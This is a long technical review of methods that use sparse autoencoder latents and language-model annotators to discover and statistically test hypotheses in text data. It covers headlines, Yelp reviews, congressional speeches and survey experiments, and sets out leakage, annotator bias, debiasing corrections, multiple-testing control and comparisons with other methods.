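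The coefficient measures what a description adds to the rest of the list, so it changes when the list changes. The separation score and the AUC don't change with the list, but they can rank descriptions differently because only the AUC depends on how common a description is. For example, the description about photography or images has the highest separation score in the headline results, 0.26, but an AUC of only 0.51. The description "surprising or unexpected action or outcome" has a separation score of 0.13 and an AUC of 0.58.

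### Leakage

The protection fails if the held-out texts are not really new. When information from them reaches the earlier steps, researchers call it leakage.

Because Upworthy reused some headlines, splitting the data by experiment can put the same headline in both the training and the held-out texts. A headline that wins in training will often win again, so a latent that the pipeline selected partly because of that headline will seem to generalise. Movva and colleagues therefore made sure that the two sets shared no headlines, and they urge other researchers to do the same. A check for identical text would miss a headline reused with one word changed, so an analyst could also compare embeddings and drop held-out headlines that nearly match a training headline.

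For the Congress data, all the chunks of a speech must stay in the same split to prevent leakage. The held-out texts should also include only one chunk per speech, because chunks from the same speech aren't independent and would make the standard errors too small. For example, suppose the 12,000 held-out chunks came from 2,400 speeches with five chunks each, and all five always had the same marks. The regression would treat them as 12,000 independent observations, so its standard errors would be too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A hypothesis that just reached p = 0.0025 would have a correct p-value of about 0.18.

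Movva and colleagues split the Congress data by speech, not by speaker, so the same members can appear in both sets. The Congress autoencoder has a latent for North Dakota, whose two senators and one representative were all Democrats at the time. A hypothesis about mentioning North Dakota would therefore probably pass the test, but it would mostly identify three people. The same problem could arise with Yelp, where reviews of one restaurant can fall in both sets. A split by speech is enough to support a claim about new speeches by the same members, but for a claim about Republicans and Democrats in general, it would be better to split by speaker, or at least to calculate standard errors that allow for each speaker's speeches being alike.

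### When the annotator makes mistakes

Testing on new texts does not protect against the annotator's mistakes, because the annotator can make the same mistakes on every set of texts. How much these mistakes distort the results depends on whether they are related to the outcome.

If the annotator's errors are unrelated to the outcome, they mostly weaken the results. Suppose 10% of texts really fit a description, and the annotator marks 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It then marks 12.5% of all texts. Of the marked texts, 64% really fit, as do 2.3% of the unmarked ones. The measured separation score is the true score multiplied by 0.64 − 0.023, or about 0.62, so a true score of −0.30 would appear as −0.19. A regression with several columns can also attribute some of the lost effect to a related description. If the annotator misses many complaints about rude staff, the regression may attribute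 part of their effect to a column for poor service in general.

Mistakes that depend on the outcome are more serious because they can create a false link between a feature and the outcome. The annotator does not receive the star rating, but it can often infer it from the full review. It may mark the same complaint about a slow waiter as "rude staff" in an angry one-star review but not in a cheerful five-star one.

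Suppose there are 1,000 one-star and 1,000 five-star reviews, and exactly 200 of each mention rude staff, so the description has no link with the rating. The annotator marks all 400 of these reviews but also marks 80 one-star reviews that do not mention rude staff. It is right on 1,920 of the 2,000 reviews, or 96%. The 480 marked reviews average 2.67 stars and the other 1,520 average 3.11. The separation score is −0.44 stars, with a p-value far below 0.0025, and more reviews would make this false result look even more certain.

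*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) covers the same kind of regression, with the annotator's yes-or-no mark as a predictor. According to the paper, ignoring the annotator's errors can bias the results even when the annotator is more than 90% accurate.

Movva and colleagues do not report how closely GPT-4o-mini's marks on the held-out headlines, reviews and speeches agree with human ones. The largest Yelp effects, with separation scores of more than two stars, are probably too big for marking errors to explain entirely, though errors may exaggerate them. The weakest hypotheses are more doubtful. For example, mentions of freedom or liberty have a separation score of 0.06 on the Congress data, which a small difference in error rates between the parties' speeches could produce.

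### How often machine marks lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in ordinary social science tasks. They had 18 language models label the texts from 37 annotation tasks that already had human labels, such as classifying the stance of a tweet or the ideology of a manifesto. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with the human labels and once with each model's labels, and counted how often the conclusions differed.

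Labels from GPT-4o-mini, one of the 18 models, gave a significant difference in 29% of cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show, and gave a significant difference in the wrong direction for another 5%. GPT-4o did only slightly better. In one task, some combinations of model and prompt led to wrong conclusions half the time even though their labels agreed closely with the human labels, with an F1 of 0.93. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation that Baumann and colleagues could account for.

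These tests used the group to predict the machine label, the reverse of HypotheSAEs. For a single description and an outcome with two values, a logistic regression gives the same coefficient in either direction. If Democrats criticise tax breaks more often than Republicans, then speeches that criticise tax breaks are more likely than other speeches to come from Democrats.

Still, 29% is not an estimate of the error rate in HypotheSAEs. Baumann and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05, and errors were most common near it, so a threshold of 0.0025 should remove some false positives. Some of the "false" findings may also be real differences that the study had too few human labels to detect. But errors remained common for p-values far from the threshold, and with held-out sets as large as those for Yelp and Congress, even a small bias can produce a statistically significant result.

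### Correcting the marks

Several methods combine machine marks on all the texts with expert marks on a random sample. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced design-based supervised learning (DSL). A model first predicts the expert's mark for each text from the machine mark and other recorded variables. The analyst then replaces each text's mark with

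ỹ = ĝ + (R / π)(y − ĝ)

where ĝ is the prediction, y is the expert's mark, R is 1 if the expert marked the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text was in the expert's sample.

For example, suppose experts mark one text in ten, chosen at random, and the prediction is 0.3 for a text whose correct mark is 1. If the text is not in the sample, its value stays at 0.3. If it is, its value becomes 0.3 + 10 × 0.7 = 7.3. The average over many random samples is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 7.3 = 1, the correct mark. This works however bad the predictions are, as long as the analyst knows the sampling probability and it is never zero. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise, because the few texts in the sample then get large corrections.

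Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the estimate instead of the individual marks. In the example of rude staff, the annotator marks 24% of reviews when the true share is 20%. If experts mark a random sample and find that the annotator's share there is four percentage points too high, the analyst subtracts four points from the 24%. PPI applies the same kind of correction to the equations that determine regression coefficients.

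In HypotheSAEs the outcome is already known and the marks are predictors. Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, deal with this case by running three regressions:

corrected β = Ω × β(machine marks, texts without expert marks) + β(expert marks, sample) − Ω × β(machine marks, sample)

Ω sets the weight of the machine marks. When it is 0, the result uses only the expert marks. Suppose Ω is 1 and the machine marks give a coefficient of −0.44 stars on the large set of reviews. On the experts' sample, the machine marks give −0.50 and the expert marks give −0.08. The corrected coefficient is −0.44 − 0.08 + 0.50 = −0.02, so the apparent effect almost disappears. Repeating the calculation on resampled texts gives a confidence interval.

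*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests having experts mark 5–10% of the texts. For Yelp, that would be 500 to 1,000 of the 10,000 held-out reviews, each checked against 20 descriptions. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* describes a method that needs no expert marks but requires at least three imperfect annotators, which may be people or models. However, their agreement is weak evidence if they share a bias. For example, three language models might all mark rude staff too often in angry reviews.

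### Tests of the corrections

*Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023) reports that with only 25 expert labels, DSL gave confidence intervals that contained the true value more than 86% of the time on all 17 of its classification tasks. This early result was encouraging, but later tests have been more mixed.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared DSL and PPI on four datasets, using labels from four models, including DeepSeek v3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team measured how close each method came to the coefficients they would get if experts labeled every text. On average, both methods came closer than a regression on the expert-labeled sample alone, and DSL usually did better than PPI. But on a dataset about misinformation, DSL did worse than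 both PPI and the expert-only regression at every sample size, and the team could not find out why. The methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels.

Baumann and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. With as few as 100 expert labels, a related method called confidence-driven inference reduced the false positive rate to the intended 5%, and DSL reduced it too. But the corrections missed real effects more often than an uncorrected mix of expert and machine labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 expert labels, using only those labels gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects. The two studies measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. A correction can bring a coefficient closer to the truth on average and still leave its confidence interval too wide to exclude zero.

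The corrections may matter less with newer models. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to label news sentences, online comments and reports of political events. They compared the models' probabilities for each category with simple labels made from the same answers. After correction, the probabilities gave more accurate coefficients in all nine combinations of model and dataset, reducing the error by 3% to 21% with PPI and by 1% to 4% with DSL. But for the comments and event reports, the uncorrected probabilities gave a smaller error than the DSL-corrected ones in five of six cases. With 300 to 450 expert labels, the correction seems to have added more error from noise than it removed from bias. An analyst cannot know in advance when this will happen, and an uncorrected confidence interval does not allow for the bias.

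Their result about probabilities also makes it more plausible that yes-or-no marks cause some of the loss at the description step on Yelp, especially since the annotator must answer no when uncertain.

All three later studies used the machine marks as the outcome, so their results may not hold for a regression on 20 overlapping columns of marks. A simpler check would help most users of HypotheSAEs. A person marks a few hundred held-out texts without seeing the outcomes, and the analyst compares the machine annotator's error rates for texts with high and low outcomes. If the rates are similar, the estimated effects are probably too small rather than invented. If the rates differ, the analyst needs a correction or should rely on the human marks.

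### Association and cause

Even a perfect score on the test would show only that a concept predicts the outcome. For the reviews and speeches, it makes little sense to say that the concept causes the outcome. Criticising tax breaks does not make a speaker a Democrat, and writing about coming back does not raise a reviewer's rating, since a good meal led to both the comment and the rating.

The headline data come closer to answering a causal question, because Upworthy randomly chose which package each visitor saw. If one headline gets more clicks than another for the same article, the difference between the packages caused it, apart from chance. But Upworthy randomised whole packages rather than individual concepts. Its editors decided which headlines mentioned surprise, and those headlines may also have been longer, more personal or more likely to mention a video.

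For example, an editor might write "Her Teacher Said She'd Never Read. She Stunned Everyone" and "Why Schools Should Spend More On Reading". If the first wins, the reason could be the surprise, the female subject, the personal story or the lack of a political message. With thousands of pairs, the regression can separate some of these effects, because headlines combine them in different ways. But it controls only for the 19 other descriptions on the list, and only as accurately as the annotator marks them. Anything that no description covers, such as the image or the length of the headline, can still explain the coefficient. Selecting within groups, as Xu and colleagues do, helps only with properties that somebody has recorded.

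An experiment that changes only the concept would remove most of this uncertainty. For each article, a researcher would write two headlines that are as similar as possible, except that only one contains surprise. The researcher would then randomly assign visitors to one of the headlines, using the same image for both. The average difference in click rate would estimate the effect of adding surprise. Annotator error would matter much less because the researcher would know which headline contains the concept.

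Changing only one thing in a headline is difficult. For example, removing "I Was Surprised At" from "I Was Surprised At The Largest Buyer Of Elections In My State" also makes the headline shorter and less personal. The researcher could write several versions of each change, add neutral versions of the same length, and use the annotator to check that the marks for the other 19 descriptions stay the same.

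Such a field experiment also needs many visitors. If 2% of them click on the plain headline and adding surprise raises this to 2.2%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level requires about 80,000 visitors per version. Researchers could pool visitors across many articles, but they could still test only a few concepts this way. The pipeline's list of hypotheses can help them choose which ones.

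## Testing every latent of a pretrained autoencoder

HypotheSAEs needs enough texts to train an autoencoder and select latents, with some left over for the final test. Many studies in economics have only a few hundred texts, often answers to an open question in a survey. *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025, revised September 2026) proposes a method for datasets of this size. The method uses a pretrained autoencoder, tests every latent in it, and has a language model describe only the latents that pass.

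Most of the examples are randomised experiments. Researchers show some respondents a piece of information (the treatment), then ask everyone the same open-ended question. The treatment takes the place of the outcome, and the task is to find concepts that are more or less common in the treated group's answers. Because the treatment is assigned at random before people write, a difference between the groups is an effect of the treatment on what they write. The method also works for a numerical variable such as a star rating, in which case the analyst regresses each concept on that variable and can control for covariates.

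### From tokens to yes-or-no marks

A few hundred texts are far too few to train an autoencoder with thousands of latents. Carlson therefore uses the Temporal Sparse Autoencoder, which other researchers trained on the internal values of one of Google's Gemma language models as it processed a very large collection of general text. The autoencoder's loss has an extra term that helps separate latents for meaning from latents for grammar. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* describes latents as "tags" for each text, and a large set of latents as a large space of possible hypotheses.

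A language model processes text token by token, so each latent has one activation per token. Carlson takes the latent's highest activation on any token in a text and records 1 if it is above zero and 0 otherwise. For example, if a latent for consumer spending has activations of 0, 0, 2.1, 0, 0.4 and 0 on an answer, the highest is 2.1, so Carlson records 1. Carlson ignores the size of the activation because researchers do not yet understand well what it means. Carlson also merges latents with identical published descriptions and drops those that are not active on any text in the dataset. This usually leaves around 5,000 of about 10,000 concepts.

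Taking the highest activation makes the marks depend on the length of the text. If a latent has a 0.5% chance of being active on any one token, it will be active somewhere in 22% of 50-token answers and 39% of 100-token answers. So a treatment that only made people write more could raise the frequency of many concepts at once. An analyst can check for this by comparing text lengths between the two groups or adding length as a control.

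### Thousands of tests at once

For each concept there is a null hypothesis, the claim that the treatment makes no difference to how often the concept appears:

P(concept present | treated) − P(concept present | untreated) = 0

To reject the null hypothesis is to conclude that the two shares differ. Carlson calls each rejection a discovery.

Testing thousands of null hypotheses at the usual 5% threshold gives mostly false discoveries when few of the effects are real. Suppose the treatment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts, and the tests detect all 100. About 495 of the other 9,900 (5%) also pass by chance. The analyst gets about 595 discoveries, and 83% of them are false.

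A Bonferroni correction, which HypotheSAEs applies to its 20 hypotheses, would divide the threshold by 10,000 instead. It limits the familywise error rate, the probability of making even one false discovery. That is a high standard for exploratory work, where a researcher might happily accept a few false discoveries in exchange for many more real ones. Carlson therefore uses the k-familywise error rate, the probability of making k or more false discoveries. If F is the number of false discoveries, the requirement is

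P(F ≥ k) ≤ α

When k = 1, this is the ordinary familywise error rate. Carlson mostly uses k = 5 and α = 0.05, so the probability of five or more false discoveries is at most 5%. If a study has 15 discoveries, a researcher can be fairly confident that at least 11 are real.

The same guarantee is worth much more for a long list. Four false discoveries would be 27% of a list of 15 but only 2.5% of a list of 162. Researchers who care about this share can fix it directly. They choose the largest share of false discoveries they will accept, γ, and if R discoveries have passed, they add the q next-strongest concepts, where q is the largest whole number with

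(k − 1 + q) / (R + q) ≤ γ

With γ = 0.10, k = 5 and R = 162, the rule adds q = 13 discoveries. Even if all 13 were false, at most 17 of the 175 discoveries would be false, which is under 10%. With R = 15, four false discoveries would already be more than 10% of the total, so the rule returns no discoveries.

### How the Romano-Wolf procedure sets the threshold

To apply the k-familywise error rate, the analyst needs to know how large the k-th largest difference among the concepts would be if the treatment had no effect. This depends on how the concepts are correlated. Twenty latents that are all active on the word "article" will tend to show large or small differences together, so they behave more like one test than like 20. Joseph Romano and Michael Wolf developed a procedure in 2007 that takes this correlation into account, and Carlson extended its proof to cases with many more concepts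 than texts.

The analyst first calculates a test statistic for each concept j, the estimated effect divided by its standard error:

Tⱼ = √n × θ̂ⱼ / σ̂ⱼ

Here n is the number of texts, θ̂ⱼ is the estimated effect, calculated as the average of the values Xᵢⱼ, and σ̂ⱼ is the standard deviation of those values. When half of the respondents receive the treatment, Xᵢⱼ is 2 if text i contains the concept and its writer was treated, −2 if it contains the concept and its writer was not treated, and 0 if it does not contain the concept.

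The analyst then simulates what chance alone would produce. For each text, the computer draws a random number ξᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and calculates for every concept

Sⱼ = (1/√n) Σᵢ ξᵢ (Xᵢⱼ − X̄ⱼ) / σ̂ⱼ

where X̄ⱼ is the average of Xᵢⱼ. Subtracting the average removes any real effect. All the concepts in a text share the same random number, so concepts that appear together in the real data also rise and fall together in the simulation. The computer records the k-th largest absolute value of Sⱼ and repeats the process, 10,000 times in Carlson's first draft. The threshold c is the value that only 5% of these records exceed, and a concept is a discovery if |Tⱼ| > c.

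This first pass is slightly too strict, because it treats every concept as if its null hypothesis might be true. If at least k concepts have passed, the procedure can "step down" by setting the rejected ones aside and calculating a new, lower threshold for the rest. But up to k − 1 of the rejected concepts may be false discoveries, so the analyst must put that many back. Writing c(K) for the threshold calculated on a set of concepts K, the new threshold is

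d = max c(A ∪ I), over all sets I of k − 1 rejected concepts

where A is the set of concepts not yet rejected. The analyst repeats this until no more concepts pass. With 162 rejected concepts and k = 5, there are about 28 million possible sets I. A shortcut puts back only the four rejected concepts with the smallest statistics, and is valid if the real effects are clearly different from zero. Carlson's simplified pseudocode stops after the first pass, which can only give fewer discoveries.

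The guarantee holds when the number of texts is large. The proof needs the fifth power of log(concepts × texts) to become small compared with the number of texts as the dataset grows. In the smallest re-analysis, with 138 texts and 5,435 concepts, the fifth power is about 450,000. The condition concerns growth, so it does not set a minimum size, but it gives little reassurance for a dataset of 138 texts. The proof also requires k to stay small. Carlson ran placebo tests, which look for effects where there are none, on one of the larger datasets and found more false discoveries than allowed only when k was above 1,700. These tests are better evidence than the theorem for a dataset of that kind, but they may not apply to the smallest one.

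The method can test a very rare concept, but it can't discover one in a small dataset. In Carlson's first draft, one analysis had 1,033 texts, and the smallest statistic among its discoveries was 3.89. A concept that appeared only in treated texts would need to appear in about 15 of them to reach that value.

### Three studies re-analysed

Carlson applied the method to data from three published economics studies. One of them, by Peter Andre and colleagues, contains two experiments. The table gives the number of texts used for the tests, the number of concepts tested and the number of discoveries.

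| Experiment | Texts | Concepts | Discoveries, k = 1 | Discoveries, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andre, expert explanation of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Andre, news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
| Bursztyn, reasons for a political stance | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Noy and Zhang, emails written with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

Accounting for the relations between concepts mattered less than raising k. A plain Bonferroni correction would have given 97 discoveries instead of 106 in the first experiment, and the same three in the second.

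Andre and colleagues studied how Americans explained the inflation of 2021 and 2022. In their main experiment, a third of the respondents read an expert's explanation that people were spending money they had saved during the pandemic. The next day, all respondents wrote their own explanations. The team coded the answers by hand for 16 factors. Compared with the control group, those who had read the expert's explanation were 37.8 percentage points more likely to mention this "pent-up demand" and 7.9 points less likely to mention the energy crisis.

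Carlson found the first effect again, with a concept described as words like "consumer", "demand" and "spending" becoming more common by nearly the same amount. For the second effect, no concept specifically about energy became less common, but several about the war in Ukraine and about international actors did. Carlson suggests that the explanation, which was about the US economy, led respondents to think less about foreign causes in general. Treated respondents also wrote more about greed and about Biden taking office, a pattern the hand-coded factors had missed, although the expert's explanation was about neither. Carlson interprets this as a domestic explanation strengthening domestic explanations that people already held. Longer answers from treated respondents could also have contributed by raising the frequency of many concepts.

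In the other experiment by Andre and colleagues, treated respondents spent five minutes reading a news article of their choice about US inflation, and the control group read about tourist attractions in Miami. With k = 1, Carlson found only three concepts, and none of their descriptions fitted well. One was the word "a" or "an" before "result". With k = 5, Carlson found 17, including supply and demand, which matched the published finding, and worker shortages, which the original study had not reported.

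Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues told participants about another person who had joined a campaign against defunding the police. Treated participants saw a tweet implying that this person had joined after reading an article supporting the campaign. Participants then wrote why they thought the person had joined. The original team compared short phrases and found that treated participants more often used words such as "article", "read" and "convincing". All five of Carlson's discoveries at k = 1 were also about articles or sources. Using k = 5 added ten more, including one about academic credentials, which became almost 10 points more common, and one about being persuaded, which became about 7 points more common. These two were new for this set of texts, but the original team had already run separate experiments on the credibility of the source and on whether people thought the person had been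 persuaded. Carlson's result suggests that the written answers alone could have pointed to both.

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave half of a group of professionals access to ChatGPT for a writing task. Those with access took 40% less time, and human graders scored their work 18% higher. Carlson analysed the texts from one task, an email to a whole company on a sensitive topic. Emails from the group with access more often contained "I hope this email finds you well", linking phrases such as "additionally", and reassuring and collaborative language. They had fewer exclamation marks and fewer informal uses of words such as "so" and "get". Carlson suggests these differences may help explain why the graders preferred these emails. Testing that would require comparing the grades of emails with and without each feature.

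Some of the 128 discoveries in these emails overlap. Three of the largest are latents for the phrase "I hope this email finds you well", and a fourth is for the words "finds" and "found". In the plots, Carlson shows only one concept from each group with very similar descriptions, which makes the results easier to read but leaves the count at 128.

### Describing and scoring the discoveries

After the tests, Claude Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, writes a phrase of three to eight words for each discovery. Its prompt contains the ten texts with the highest activations, and the tokens that caused those activations are marked and rated from 1 to 10. Claude is instructed to ignore the general topic of the texts, since all the answers to a question about inflation, for example, are about inflation.

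A second model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, then scores the phrase on texts not used in the tests, which make up between 10% and 20% of each dataset. It classifies each text as fitting the phrase or not, and the score is the share of texts where this classification matches the latent's mark. Carlson counts a discovery as "well-interpreted" if the score is above 0.75.

This threshold is easy to pass for a rare concept. If a latent is active on 10% of the texts, a phrase that fits no text at all scores 0.90. Carlson defines versions of the score based on precision and recall, on which such a phrase would do poorly, but reports accuracy because it is common practice. The scores are also noisy. The email scores come from about 35 held-out texts, so a phrase with a true accuracy of 0.75 could easily score anywhere from 0.61 to 0.89.

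A more basic difference from HypotheSAEs is that the statistical guarantee covers the latents, not their descriptions. In a hypothetical experiment with 500 treated and 500 untreated respondents, a latent could be active on 200 treated answers and 100 untreated ones, a difference of 20 percentage points, while its description fits only 50 of those 200 answers and 50 of those 100, or 10% of each group.

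| | Latent active | Description fits |
|---|---|---|
| Treated answers (500) | 200 | 50 |
| Untreated answers (500) | 100 | 50 |
| Difference | 20 points | 0 points |

The description matches the latent on 800 of the 1,000 answers, so its score is 0.80 and it counts as well-interpreted. But the treatment has no effect on what the description names. HypotheSAEs would reject this description at its final test, which uses only the annotator's marks. A researcher who uses Carlson's method can reduce the risk by having a model mark all the answers for each description and checking whether the groups still differ. This would catch a case like this one, but it is not an independent test, because the same answers helped to select the latent.

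### Filtering or testing everything

Carlson argues that a researcher who tests every latent has fewer opportunities to steer the result. The set of concepts is fixed and public, and the researcher can announce the choice of autoencoder before the experiment. Carlson compares this to a pre-analysis plan, a document in which economists commit to particular tests in advance. A researcher who filters the latents makes more choices, such as the size of the autoencoder, the selection rule and the number of hypotheses, and could try several combinations until one gives a convenient result.

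The results still depend on the choice of autoencoder. In the first draft, Carlson analysed the Bursztyn data with a different pretrained autoencoder and made 11 discoveries with k = 5, compared with 15 in the revision. He highlighted a 13-point fall in words expressing uncertainty, such as "might", and a 12-point rise in mentions of reading only part of an article. Neither appears in the revised discussion. Announcing the autoencoder in advance prevents a researcher from picking the most convenient one, but does not remove this dependence.

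The other argument is that filtering requires separate texts for selection and testing, while Carlson's method needs no split except for the small share of texts used to score descriptions.

With 5,000 independent tests, keeping the chance of any false discovery to at most 5% requires a statistic of about 4.4, while the k = 5 rule requires about 3.5. A researcher who uses half of the texts to select 20 latents, and tests them on the other half with a Bonferroni correction, needs only 3.0. But halving the number of texts divides each statistic by √2 on average, so this is equivalent to needing about 4.3 on all the texts. By this rough calculation, filtering this way is about as strict as allowing a 5% chance of any false discovery across all 5,000 tests, and much stricter than the k = 5 rule. The latents with real effects must also make the top 20 in the first half, which is less likely when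 that half contains only 69 texts.

Filtering latents doesn't always require splitting the data. In another re-analysis, of survey answers about what causes high inflation, Carlson had no groups to compare and measured how often each concept came up. Latents for ordinary grammar would have filled the list, so Carlson dropped the half of the latents that were most often active in the general text used to train the autoencoder. This filter doesn't use the survey answers, so it cannot favour concepts that happen to be common in them, and the guarantee still holds.

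Filtering by predictiveness makes more sense as the dataset grows. With 200,000 texts in two equal groups, a concept that appears in 10% of one group and 10.5% of the other would pass the k = 5 rule. A large share of the 5,000 concepts might pass, and the researcher would then need to rank them, whereas filtering with a Lasso gives a short list. Splitting the data also does little harm at this size. The filtering approach trains its autoencoder on the texts themselves, so the latents can be specific to restaurant reviews or speeches in a way that latents learned from general text may not be. The triangle inequality that Movva and colleagues proved is another reason to select by prediction first.

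For an experiment with a few hundred open answers, testing every latent of a pretrained autoencoder is better, because there are too few texts to train a useful autoencoder and splitting them would miss too many real effects. For tens of thousands of texts with an outcome, it makes more sense to train an autoencoder on them, filter its latents, and test the descriptions on held-out texts. With a few thousand texts, a researcher can combine the two approaches by selecting the pretrained latents that best predict the outcome on one half of the texts and testing their descriptions on the other half.

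## Comparison with topic models, supervised networks and language models

Most of the evidence that autoencoder pipelines find more predictors than other methods comes from one set of experiments. Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with a topic model (BERTopic), a supervised network whose units a language model describes (NLParam), and a language model that proposes hypotheses directly (HypoGeniC). All four methods returned the same number of hypotheses for each dataset, and GPT-4o-mini annotated the held-out texts for all four.

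### How the other three methods work

BERTopic, which Maarten Grootendorst published in 2022, groups texts into clusters of similar embeddings and treats each cluster as a topic. Clustering doesn't use the outcome, so Movva and colleagues used a Lasso on topic membership to select the topics that best predict it. A language model then names each selected topic from a sample of its texts and its most characteristic words. The main limitation is that each text belongs to a single topic. A review that praises the sushi and complains about a slow waiter goes into one cluster, but it can activate separate autoencoder latents for the praise and the complaint.

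NLParam (Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, 2024) starts by training a neural network to predict the outcome from the embeddings through a narrow layer with one unit for each hypothesis wanted. A language model proposes phrases for each unit, and the annotator marks whether each phrase applies to each training text. NLParam keeps a phrase only if its marks improve the prediction, then repeats the process. In these experiments it ran for ten rounds with three candidate phrases per unit. HypotheSAEs tests phrases only at the end, while NLParam tests them during training, which requires a lot of annotation.

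HypoGeniC (Yangqiaoyu Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes the task to a language model, shows it some labelled examples and asks for hypotheses. It then tests them on more training texts and scores each one with a bandit rule, which favours hypotheses that have done well or have had few trials so far. The language model uses the texts that the current hypotheses got wrong to propose new ones.

### Tests with known answers

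Movva and colleagues ran the tests with known answers on about 12,000 Wikipedia articles in 69 subcategories and about 21,000 congressional bills from 2007 to 2017 in 70 subtopics. People had already assigned the categories. The outcome was 1 for texts in the five most common categories and 0 for the rest, and the task was to identify those five categories. A harder version used the 15 most common Wikipedia subcategories.

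Each method returned as many hypotheses as there were true topics. The annotator marked 2,000 held-out texts, and an algorithm paired each hypothesis with a topic so that the pairs correlated as strongly as possible. There were three scores:

- F1 measures how closely the texts marked for a hypothesis match the texts in its paired topic.
- Surface similarity compares the wording. GPT-4o gives 1 if the hypothesis and the topic are the same, 0.5 if they are related and 0 if they are distinct.
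- AUC measures how well all the hypotheses together predict the outcome.

| Test | Score | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 5 topics | F1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia, 5 topics | Surface similarity | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Wikipedia, 5 topics | AUC | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Wikipedia, 15 topics | F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
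| Wikipedia, 15 topics | Surface similarity | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Wikipedia, 15 topics | AUC | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Bills, 5 topics | F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Bills, 5 topics | Surface similarity | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bills, 5 topics | AUC | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

HypotheSAEs had the best score in eight of the nine comparisons. BERTopic scored higher in the ninth, surface similarity on the bills, by 0.88 to 0.78. The published version's abstract reports an F1 gain of at least 0.06, but this is an average over the three tests. The gains over BERTopic were 0.10 and 0.07 on Wikipedia and 0.02 on the bills.

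These tests suit a topic model because each article or bill has exactly one category. Giving each text one topic therefore doesn't hurt BERTopic's results. Most real outcomes, such as star ratings, depend on several properties of the same text. The hand-picked activation range also improved HypotheSAEs' results somewhat on Wikipedia.

The other two methods, NLParam and HypoGeniC, did much worse, probably because the outcome combines unrelated subjects. NLParam's network only has to separate texts labeled one from texts labeled zero, so a single unit could be active on both Simpsons episodes and storms, and no short phrase would describe it. HypoGeniC's language model has to identify five separate subjects from small batches of examples. On the five-topic Wikipedia test, three of NLParam's five hypotheses and two of HypoGeniC's were unrelated to any of the true topics. BERTopic returned several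 hypotheses about state highways and none about battles.

The table below shows what HypotheSAEs found in the same test.

| True topic | Hypothesis | F1 | Surface similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpsons episodes | episodes of The Simpsons | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Roads in the northeastern US | a New York State Route | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Atlantic tropical cyclones | hurricanes or tropical storms | 0.52 | 1.0 |
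| Musicians, bands and composers | a rock band or musical act | 0.39 | 0.5 |
| Battles since 1800 | a historical battle | 0.36 | 0.5 |

GPT-4o gave the storm hypothesis full marks for wording, although it leaves out "Atlantic". If the hypothesis fits every article on an Atlantic storm, its F1 of 0.52 means that only about a third of the articles it fits are on Atlantic storms. A hypothesis can therefore name the right subject and still do poorly at identifying which texts belong to the topic.

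### Tests on headlines, reviews and speeches

The three real datasets have no true answers to compare with, so Movva and colleagues had each method produce 20 hypotheses per dataset and counted those that were significant in a regression on all 20, using the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. They also measured how well the 20 together predicted the outcome.

| Method | Headlines: significant, AUC | Yelp: significant, R² | Congress: significant, AUC | Significant out of 60 |
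|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15, 0.69 | 15, 0.76 | 15, 0.70 | 45 |
| NLParam | 5, 0.66 | 11, 0.58 | 8, 0.65 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 1, 0.62 | 12, 0.65 | 10, 0.64 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 3, 0.65 | 12, 0.78 | 5, 0.68 | 20 |

HypotheSAEs found nearly twice as many significant hypotheses as the next best method. Almost half of its lead over NLParam comes from the headlines dataset, and on Yelp it found only three more significant hypotheses than BERTopic or HypoGeniC. Its lead in prediction is smaller. On the Congress dataset, for example, HypoGeniC found a third as many significant hypotheses, but its AUC was only about 0.03 lower.

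BERTopic probably does poorly on the headlines because both headlines in a pair advertise the same article. They will often fall into the same cluster, and a shared topic cannot predict which one wins. Still, BERTopic's one significant hypothesis, about emotional reactions to short videos, has an AUC of 0.59, the highest of any single headline hypothesis from the four methods.

On the Congress speeches, NLParam returned vague phrases, such as "addresses a critical national issue" and "expresses strong support or opposition". These predict party to some extent, but a political scientist would learn very little from them. BERTopic returned some more specific hypotheses, including ones about the Darfur conflict, Asian Pacific American communities and oversight of defence contracts in Iraq. Speeches on each of these subjects are at least 30 percentage points more likely to come from Democrats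 than other speeches are, but they are so rare that each hypothesis has an AUC of 0.50.

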